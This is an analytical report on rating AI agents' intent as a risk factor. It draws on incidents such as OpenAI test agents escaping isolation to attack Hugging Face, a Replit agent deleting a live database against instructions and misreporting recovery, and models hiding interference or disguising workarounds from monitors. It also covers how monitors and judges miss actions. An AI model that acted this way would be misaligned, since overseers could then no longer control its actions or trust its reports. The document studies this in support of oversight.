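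Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without authority in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change once. The other ten models hid nothing in 200 runs, but most sometimes blocked or altered the experiment and told the team. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave hardly any misaligned responses in *AM-Bench*, did this in 11 of 20 runs.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because they refined the scenario by testing it on some of the models and because 20 runs is a small sample. In 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, the output also included a remark that the situation might be a test. The contrast in Sonnet 4.6's results still matters to an assessor. A model can have a very good record when misbehaving would protect it but a much poorer one when it judges its instructions to be wrong, and a single intent score would hide the difference.

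### Information about likelihood, or a new name for actions

The models in *AM-Bench* had the same tools and opportunities, yet their misalignment rates differed by a factor of about 300. Such tests therefore provide information about likelihood that a list of permissions does not. However, the rates apply to scenarios built around a conflict, so an assessor would also have to estimate how often such conflicts arise in the company's own work.

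A sceptic can accept all of this and still object to the word. The benchmark counted actions. An assessor could enter the result as a failure rate, as an engineer would for a pump, and never mention intent. For intent to deserve its own dimension, it has to improve the forecast after the assessor has already taken account of access and past behaviour:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{access, past actions, intent}) \neq P(\text{harm} \mid \text{access, past actions})$$

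Neither Forrester's post nor the articles by Silverfort and Copty and colleagues report a test of this.

The view that intent should be its own risk dimension probably holds in some cases, at least if an agent's "past actions" are recorded only as a count of incidents. Suppose two recruitment agents have each opened a forbidden personnel file once. The first searched for "candidate files" and opened a folder with a misleading name. The second was denied access to the folder, found a backup copy, and read that. The incident count and the damage are identical, but renaming the folder will probably prevent a repeat by the first agent and not by the second. Lynch and colleagues similarly argue that safeguards need to differ depending on whether a model missed the problem or recognised it and went ahead.

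The evidence that distinguishes the two agents is still a record of actions, including the refusal and what followed it. The sceptic is therefore right that intent isn't a separate thing behind the logged actions. Forrester's definition is consistent with this, because it locates intent in the relation between the path and the constraints. The concept adds a way of reading the log and a reason to keep refused attempts as well as completed ones.

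Treating intent as a separate dimension also gives the assessor something to look for before there are any logs. In *AM-Bench*, misalignment almost disappeared when the agent faced neither a threat nor an opportunity, so an assessor can ask where an agent's objective is likely to conflict with its limits. The recruiter's request created such a conflict because the most useful evidence about who stays was in files the agent should not open. A target that the agent could meet using only the applications would have been safer, even with the same model and permissions.

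If a company rates intent, it should use the rating to inform its estimate of likelihood. Multiplying likelihood, harm and intent would count the model's behaviour in tests twice if the likelihood estimate already reflected it.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

Critics can fairly say that the vocabulary encourages people to imagine a mind. *Introducing AEGIS* credits agents with infinite "willpower", and Rapid7 writes of a workload behaving with "curiosity". Such language can lead investigators to look for a grudge when the cause is a badly chosen target, and can shift blame from the company that set the target to the software that pursued it. The explanation by Kutasov and colleagues is a good reason for caution, since a model can produce a blackmail threat by continuing a familiar kind of story, without any settled wish to survive.

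Forrester would probably answer that its definition doesn't require the agent to have a mind. The objective is a text that someone wrote, the constraints are policies and permissions, and the path is a series of logged actions. An assessor can compare the three without deciding whether the agent wants anything, just as an auditor can find that a payment broke a rule without knowing what the clerk felt. The employees whose sick-leave records the agent read are harmed whether or not it had a motive.

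That answer defends the definition better than the category of purposeful harm, because a relation between a target, some rules and a log has no purpose. If the purpose belongs to a hostile user or developer, the category describes an attacker's intent, which NIST's method already rates. If it belongs to the agent, Forrester needs an observable test. One candidate is whether the agent encountered a constraint, recognized it, and then got the same result another way. The agent that read the backup copy would meet that test and the one that opened the misnamed folder would not, although neither necessarily wished anyone harm.

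## What recorded incidents show about causes

Investigators seldom have the records to show that an agent recognised a limit and deliberately bypassed it. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how much investigators can establish. A thief used the Drift chat agent's access keys to copy companies' customer records, and a Replit coding agent deleted a live database. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while taking a test, and an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal.

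### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, let those companies connect it to Salesforce, where many businesses keep sales and support records, and to other services such as email. Each connection used an OAuth token, a stored key that lets one application act inside another without a password.

An attacker stole these tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), reports that the attacker used them from about 8 to 18 August 2025 to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

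Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft. Larsen and colleagues don't report how the attacker was first detected. The attacker had deleted the jobs that ran the searches, but the logs survived, so customers could still check what data had been stolen.

The chat agent made no decisions in this incident, so neither a better score for resisting prompt injection nor a rating of its intent would have helped. The harm depended on which records the tokens gave access to, and a customer could have found that out before connecting Drift.

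Inferring the attacker's intent did help with the clean-up, though. Google's team judged that the main aim was to harvest credentials, because the attacker searched the exported data for passwords and cloud access keys. So it told customers to replace any credentials they found in their records, as well as the Drift tokens. A company that assumed the attacker wanted sales leads might have cancelled only the tokens and left a working password in an old support case.

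### The deleted Replit database

Replit's agent builds and runs software from instructions in plain language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using it to build an application. The agent could write to the production database, which held the application's live records. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without his permission.

The agent deleted the database anyway. By Lemkin's public account, it held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. He discovered the deletion when he questioned the agent, which also told him, wrongly, that nobody could restore the data. He later recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from production ones.

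No attacker was involved, and the safety engineer's method fits this case well. Deleting a database is sometimes the right command, and an analyst who asked when it would be unsafe would quickly have answered "while the database is live."

The agent did break an instruction it had received, as a supporter of rating intent could point out, but its actions don't show whether it considered the instruction and overrode it or lost track of it. The instruction was only text, and the agent didn't have to bypass any block to break it. The agent later told Lemkin that it had panicked, but that isn't independent evidence. Separating the databases would have prevented the loss in either case.

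### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether a model can break into software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a piece of text called a flag. In July 2026, OpenAI began a round of these tests with tens of thousands of agents. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

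OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products. The agents also lacked the instructions and automatic reviews that its commercial agents have. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production setup could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate a rate for ordinary deployments. OpenAI ran those experiments itself, but even a much smaller reduction would make the July figures a poor guide to how an office agent would behave.

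The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, with help from the research group Redwood Research. It attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never intended to release it.

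Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents that were stuck exploited the package service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online, and from 11 July about 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

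The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production data-processing workers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through AI-assisted monitoring of its security records and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, which helped the two companies work out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

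### The warnings before July

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the package service. Security staff closed the route they knew about and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages.

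The tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found new ways to leave messages and get online.

A safety engineer could explain much of this without attributing aims to the agents. OpenAI had set impossible tasks by mistake, put supposedly separate agents on one shared service, and had no reliable way to get a worrying observation to someone who would understand it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage did not realize the message board was significant.

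A random fault would be unlikely to reappear by a new route within about a day of the repair. The staff had repaired one weakness in the service, but the agents still had unsolvable tasks and rarely gave up, so they still had a reason to look for another. An assessor who asked what the agents were trying to achieve would have had better grounds for expecting a second escape. So would an assessor who looked only at their past actions, if they had received the May and June observations.

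### Answers or the scorer

Early accounts gave a simple explanation for the break-in. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. The Decoder described the aim as stealing solutions, and OpenAI's August technical report also describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

In a report published on the same day as OpenAI's, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (the software that marks the test) rather than by stealing answers.

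Their explanation starts within hours of the agents setting up the message board, when they worked out from published material how to produce the correct flag for any task. The agents had also read that the scorer would check how an agent obtained its flag, so they expected it to reject theirs. To deceive the scorer, they needed to know how it worked.

The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. OpenAI's post says this misunderstanding caused many agents to continue attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the flag. It also calls the search for solutions "a primary driver" of the incident.

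To study the motives more closely, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The analysis gave each agent a tag for every reason that appeared in its recorded reasoning:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
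| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two tags. When each agent was assigned only one main motive, that motive was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

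An investigator who saw only that an agent had copied a file could not easily tell which of these motives it had, because the same file could serve both. A record of another model's attempt, for example, might contain a solution and also show what the scorer accepted.

The tags are weak evidence, even with the reasoning available. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect them in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did the analysis and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that the agents had faked, although the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

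The investigation was also unusually well equipped. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, and they used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. A company that rents a model usually can't see its raw reasoning. The main motive remained uncertain even with this much evidence, so a confident claim about an agent's motive in an ordinary incident report deserves some suspicion.

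What the agents were looking for could still affect the remedy. If they were mainly looking for solutions, OpenAI could make solutions harder to find. That would do little about agents that already had the flag and were trying to find out how the scorer would treat it. Telling those agents clearly how the test is marked, and giving them an acceptable way to report a task as impossible, might have helped more.

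Some agents also took their objectives from other agents. OpenAI describes one that noted in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. The agent paused, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This resembles a prompt injection, except that no outside attacker wrote the instruction.

### Knowing that the attack was out of scope

There is stronger evidence that agents recognised the limit they were crossing. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. They checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, but the quotations they give make an innocent misunderstanding unlikely.

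More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. A few held back, including one that decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's servers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical review, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did.

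The 90% figure covers only agents that had already found an unauthorised channel and kept using it, so it can't be applied to agents in general. But it shows that recognising a limit did little to restrain these agents.

An assessor can therefore sometimes establish that an agent knowingly broke a limit without establishing what it wanted. The agents knowingly broke a limit whether they were after answers or the scorer. Forrester's reading, that they were trying to satisfy a test objective and not to hack a company, fits both motives. The knowing breach probably matters more than the motive for deciding how far to trust an agent with a written restriction.

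### Whose expectation counts

Under the definition in MIT's AI Risk Repository, which depends on whether an outcome was expected, the Hugging Face case can be classified in more than one way:

| Whose expectation | Evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The agents that planned the break-in | Their reasoning discussed getting into Hugging Face as a step towards passing the test | Intentional, with an AI system as the cause |
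| The OpenAI staff who ran the test | They wanted to measure the models' ability and did not intend an attack on another company | Unintentional |
| An agent that joined mainly to explore | It expected to gain access but had no clear idea what it would find | Depends on whether the outcome is the access or the loss of data |

The disagreement about motive doesn't affect these results, because access to Hugging Face was an expected step in either plan. The staff's position is less simple than the table suggests, because some people at OpenAI knew by July that agents had got online without permission. MIT's definition refers to what someone did expect, so failing to foresee another escape would still count as unintentional, even if an investigator could argue that the company should have expected it.

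A classification made before 20 July would have differed again, although the damage to Hugging Face was the same. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police, and its disclosure referred to an "agentic attacker" that might be using a jailbroken or unrestricted model. Anyone entering the case in a database that week could reasonably have recorded a hostile human using AI as a tool. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) states that no human directed the attack.

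### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. That outcome could have several causes. A file can be non-public because it requires a login or because its owner never published the address. If the agent followed an unprotected link, it might have had no sign that it was crossing a limit, and the main fault would lie in the portal's configuration. If it was refused access and looked for another way in, its behavior was more like that of the agents at Hugging Face.

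An investigator could use a record of the agent's requests, including the refused ones, to distinguish these cases. Without that record, the investigator would be guessing whether the access was intentional or accidental. The same applies when a company's own research agent finds a document it should not have been able to open.

### What databases and surveys can count

Well-known cases can't show how common each cause is, and public incident databases miss whatever nobody notices or reports. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has reported agents escaping isolated environments to cheat on tasks. The Hugging Face incident was therefore not unique. But AI developers watch their agents closely during tests and can read their reasoning, while an ordinary company may never learn that its invoice agent opened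 the wrong folder, so databases probably contain too few accidents that are hard to notice.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated for the "motives" behind them. This would improve the evidence on causes, though the Hugging Face investigation gives some idea of the resources it would take.

The share of each cause also depends on what the database counts, so a claim that most incidents have a particular cause means little unless the unit is clear. The Drift theft was one campaign that may have affected more than 700 organisations. The Hugging Face intrusion involved about 700 agents and one main victim. In a count of events, attackers and agents would each be responsible for one. In a count of affected organisations, the attacker would be responsible for nearly all, and in a count of misbehaving agents, the agents would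 be responsible for all.

Surveys can reach companies that would not publish an incident. Two from 2026 cover unauthorised or out-of-scope actions by agents. Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, produced one, and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) produced the other for Cequence. Security vendors paid for both, and they benefit when the problem looks large.

Neither survey separates the causes. A security manager who reports an unauthorised action could be thinking of a stolen token, a deleted database or an agent that worked around a refusal, so even a very high percentage would not support any one of the four views over the others. It could show that companies need better control over their agents, but not whether an intent rating would provide it. A more useful survey would have respondents state what started their most recent incident and which records they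 used to determine that.

### Which view would have flagged each case

Almost any method can seem to predict an incident once the outcome is known. A fairer test is whether each view's usual questions would have led an assessor to the weakness before the incident.

Asking about possible damage works well for Drift and Replit, where the assessor only had to look at what the agent's access allowed. It is harder to apply to Hugging Face. On paper, the agents had no internet access, so an assessor who relied on the settings would have recorded a small blast radius. To see the possible damage, the assessor would have had to test the isolation against a capable attacker or ask what the shared package service could reach.

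Asking about intent would have helped most in the Hugging Face incident, because there is clear reason to expect cheating when a persistent agent is given an impossible task. It would not have helped anyone predict the target, and it would not have helped at all in the Drift incident.

| Incident | Start from attackers | Treat as accidents | Start from possible damage | Assess the agent's intent |
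|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Yes: a thief with the tokens doesn't need to deceive the model | Unlikely: the harm began with a theft | Yes: the tokens opened customers' records | No: the agent chose nothing |
| Replit | No: there was no attacker to trace | Yes: deletion is unsafe while the database is live | Yes: the agent could delete production data | Partly: it might have prompted a test of whether the agent obeyed a freeze |
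| Hugging Face | Partly: only if the assessor treated the tested agents as attackers | Partly: impossible tasks and a shared service were visible hazards | Only if someone tested the isolation | Yes for the risk of cheating, no for the target |
| Medicare portal | Yes for the portal's owner, if its files were exposed | Yes, if the agent could open them by following a link | Yes, if the agent could browse outside sites freely | Only if its task gave it a reason to get past a refusal |

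## Whether an agent's intent can be measured

Nobody can observe an agent's intent directly, so an assessor has to infer it from what the agent does, what it writes while working, or how it behaves in tests. The claim that intent can be measured may mean that investigators can infer it after an incident, that a monitor can infer it during an action, or that an assessor can rate it before approving the agent. These claims need different evidence, and a company could accept one and reject the others.

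*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors built from language models, measures the two kinds of error that any method for flagging bad actions can make. The miss rate is the share of real misbehaviour that a monitor lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless behaviour that it flags. The detection rate is 100% minus the miss rate. A high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor could reach 100% detection by flagging everything.

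### Comparing each action with the task

If the invoice agent opens a payroll folder, software can compare that step with the instruction to pay this month's invoices. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. They count an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction and nobody else's, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and could reasonably contribute to the task. A clumsy or unsuccessful step can still be aligned. Their benchmark, MisActBench, contains 2,264 hand-labelled actions, 1,000 of them misaligned.

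The team's monitor, DeAction, checks each action before the agent takes it. A model first does a quick check and approves any action that clearly belongs to the task. For the remaining actions, it looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts the result and compares that result with the user's goal. In its best configuration, DeAction caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions, and 89.9% of the actions it flagged were misaligned. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the aligned actions.

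InferAct, an older method, comes closer to measuring intent because it infers from an agent's actions which task the agent seems to be doing and compares that task with the instruction. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, it caught 96% of the misaligned actions. But it also flagged about 81% of the legitimate actions, and fewer than half of its flags were correct.

DeAction caught 89.9% of actions that followed an attacker's planted instructions, 73.8% of those that caused harm by accident, and 67.7% of those that were just irrelevant to the task. Ning and colleagues then had it name the cause of each action it had correctly flagged. When it answered "accidental harm", it was right only 40.6% of the time, and it recognised only about half of the accidental cases. DeAction was much better at detecting that an action didn't fit the task than at identifying why, which is a problem for any scheme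 that, like Forrester's, separates accidental from purposeful harm.

The recorded agents used models from 2024 and 2025, and the team inserted some of the deviations itself, so the rates may not hold for newer agents. In a live trial on ordinary tasks with no attacker, DeAction flagged 15.9% of all steps. The agents still completed about as many tasks as before, because DeAction returned each flagged action with an explanation so the agent could revise it. The monitor would have been unusable if a person had needed to review every flag.

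### A second model as the judge

A company can also put a second model between the agent and its tools and have it decide whether the user authorised each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the best-documented example, a judge that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the judge to make a bad decision. It also removes all tool outputs so that text planted in them can't reach the judge. A fast filter screens each risky command, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags.

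The judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed.

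In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but misjudged what the user had meant to allow. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the judge would treat this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic's newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the judge blocked 89% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands. After improvements, the judge's miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI systems, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic sells the product these figures describe, and it still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

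The judge did much worse on a harder test. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together. The judge missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (19.8%). It therefore blocked both kinds at almost the same rate, so a block was practically useless for telling whether an action was authorised. This is a second-hand account of a small experiment, but its cases resemble the ambiguous requests that caused most of the misses in Anthropic's own data.

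Judges do much better when permissions are written down. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, gave models 1,215 requests and the formal access policies that applied to them. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, approved one of 448 forbidden requests and refused 10 of 767 permitted ones. The choice of judge also matters a great deal, since a smaller model from the same family approved 261 of the forbidden requests.

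Adding another judge isn't always an improvement. When Jing and colleagues required a second model to agree with Qwen3.5-27B, they removed its one wrong approval but also 171 approvals of permitted requests. They also found that the system could block an action without the judge detecting a problem. In another part of the test, the smaller model gave no usable decision on about three-quarters of the requests under one review format, and the system blocked all of them. Counting every blocked action as a success would have overrated the judge.

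These experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of written permission. But they suggest that a company would gain more from stating precisely what a task allows than from asking a model to guess what the user wanted. The judge would then check whether the agent stayed within the scope the company defined, and would hardly need to consider the agent's intent.

Model judges also have trouble recognising when an agent wrongly reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) scores them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, no judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. Small text classifiers trained on the same kind of work scored 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on a second benchmark. For the same amount of human review, the classifiers found four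 to eight times as many false reports as the best judge. For high-stakes work, the paper recommends checking the agent's claim directly against the state of the system.

### Deviation from past behaviour

A monitor can learn an agent's usual tools, folders and sequence of steps and flag the exceptions, much as banks look for card fraud by learning what a customer normally buys. Zenity's *Beyond Authorization* calls this the most promising technique for monitoring agents as they run, but adds that companies struggle to apply it to every agent without overwhelming their analysts with false alarms. Zenity sells such monitoring, and its article gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

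The closest academic figures are for language models in general rather than the activity logs of company agents. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combines a guard model, which looks for known kinds of bad behaviour, with detectors that measure how unusual a text is. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the guard model caught 38.8% of the misaligned cases on average. Adding two detectors raised this to 44.8%, so the combined monitor still missed more than half of the cases.

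An unusual action isn't necessarily a bad one. When Anthropic's incident-response agent first asked another agent for a code change, a monitor of this kind could reasonably have flagged the message, even though the request led to a working repair. The recruitment agent that read 140 personnel files on its first run had no past behaviour to deviate from. If the agent had kept reading them every week, that would have become part of its baseline. Changing the agent's model would also make the baseline out of date.

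### One million actions

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents take one million actions a year and that 100 of them are off-purpose. The monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

$$\text{true alarms} = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$$

$$\text{false alarms} = 999{,}900 \times 0.01 = 9{,}999$$

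$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Spending 15 minutes on each alarm would take an analyst about 2,500 hours a year, and the analyst would probably stop looking carefully long before finishing.

The next table applies the published rates to the same invented year. The rates come from different tests, so they don't rank the monitors.

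| Monitor and test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented monitor | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| DeAction on MisActBench | 76.8% | about 7% | 77 | about 68,000 | 0.1% |
| Claude Code's judge, Anthropic's real cases | 83% | 0.4% | 83 | about 4,000 | 2% |
| Claude Code's judge, ambiguous permissions | 19% | 19.8% | 19 | about 198,000 | 0.01% |
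| Guard model with two detectors | 44.8% | 1% | 45 | 9,999 | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B with written policies | 99.8% | 1.3% | 100 | about 13,000 | 0.8% |

Catching more off-purpose actions would barely reduce the share of false alarms, because such actions are so rare here. Qwen3.5-27B caught nearly everything in its test, but more than 99% of its alarms would be false at this rate. A monitor that caught 95% of off-purpose actions could flag only about one in 10,500 harmless actions if half of its alarms were to be real.

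The assumption that serious cases are rare seems reasonable. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra, its most capable widely released model at the time, and had a monitor grade the results. The monitor flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It also flagged milder problems in 13.6% of the tasks. A company that wanted even small overstatements flagged would therefore have about 200 times as many flags to review as one that wanted only the serious cases.

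Checking only high-impact actions can considerably increase the share of alarms that are real. Suppose that 10,000 of the million actions are payments, deletions or messages to outsiders, and that these include 60 of the 100 off-purpose actions. The same monitor now produces 57 true alarms and about 99 false ones, so about 36% of its alarms are real. The share rises because off-purpose actions now make up one in 167 of the actions checked, compared with one in 10,000 before, while the monitor's accuracy stays the same. However, the company misses 43 off-purpose actions, including 40 that the monitor never checked.

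The improvement depends on off-purpose actions being concentrated in the high-impact group. If they were spread evenly, the group would contain only one of them, and the share of alarms that are real would stay below 1%, though staff would still have only about 100 alarms a year to read. Either way, someone has to decide which actions are high-impact before monitoring starts, so this use of intent depends on an earlier assessment of possible damage.

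False alarms also matter less when no person has to deal with them. Claude Code's judge returns a blocked command to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm adds one more attempt. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops and prompts the user.

The evidence therefore moderately supports the claim that software can judge intent during an action, if "intent" means whether the action fits a stated task. Such judgements are accurate enough to justify making an agent pause or try again. The support is weak if "intent" means why the agent is acting. In most of these tests, a flag alone would be poor grounds for accusing a person or an agent of deliberate wrongdoing.

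### The agent's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can contain evidence of intent that a log of actions lacks. For example, if a log shows that the recruitment agent opened a forbidden file, the agent's chain of thought might show whether it had noticed the rule.

OpenAI tests how much this text reveals by having one model answer questions about what another did. The monitoring model sees the other model's reasoning, its actions, or both. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. OpenAI scores them with a measure that combines detection and false alarms, so its main results can't be added directly to the table above.

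Astra's reasoning was less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. Its actions were more revealing, but a monitor given both generally did worse with Astra. Much of the decline came from Astra writing less before acting, sometimes almost nothing, and the gap narrowed when it wrote more.

Longer reasoning doesn't solve the whole problem, because what the model writes may not reflect what drives its action. When OpenAI changed the material it gave Astra in one set of health questions, the answers shifted. Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, so a reader could not easily see the change's influence. In coding tasks that the models could not complete honestly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI doesn't regard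 this as necessarily deliberate concealment, but an assessor who trusted the text would still have rated Astra's intent too favourably.

OpenAI also measures how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. A high score is a bad sign because reasoning text that a model can control is weaker evidence of how it reached a decision. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection by monitors when testers pushed it to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that its concerns rest largely on such adversarial tests, and concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

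The cause of the change is unclear. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra than about other developers adopting the technique. OpenAI is fairly sure that the design doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and is still investigating.

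Written reasoning is most useful after an incident. Investigators already know that something went wrong, so they don't have to find one bad action among 10,000 harmless ones, and they can compare the text with logs, files and the damage. An expert cited by Fortune said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. The reasoning was better evidence that the agents had knowingly crossed a limit than of their goals, about which METR could offer only a tentative view.

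The claim that intent can be inferred after an incident is therefore the best supported of the three, but it depends on someone having kept the records. A company that can't see the raw reasoning has to rely on the agent's actions or ask the developer. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers, which gives them some protection but not an intent score.

### Tests before approval

Before approval there are no actions to judge, so an assessor has to predict the agent's behaviour from tests. OpenAI ran several on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards that normally surround them:

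| Situation | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reviewer has refused a command | Trying to get around the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| The work environment has denied access or given a warning | Looking for another way to the same result | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking task has a forbidden shortcut nearby | Making a substantial attack on the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
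| Office work has ambiguous instructions and complex permissions | Causing an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every row, which is reasonable evidence that it is less inclined to exceed its limits. It isn't clear how an assessor would turn the last column into a single rating, because Astra respected every refusal by the reviewer but worked around about a fifth of the barriers in the work environment. An office agent could encounter both on the same day.

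Small changes to the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. A score from one version would be badly wrong for the other.

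Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research used more artificial scenarios and found it in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this awareness and its own short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

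Awareness of being tested could bias a result either way. A model might behave better because it suspects someone is watching, or worse because it believes nothing in the exercise is real. The second is possible in AISI's exercises, where Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

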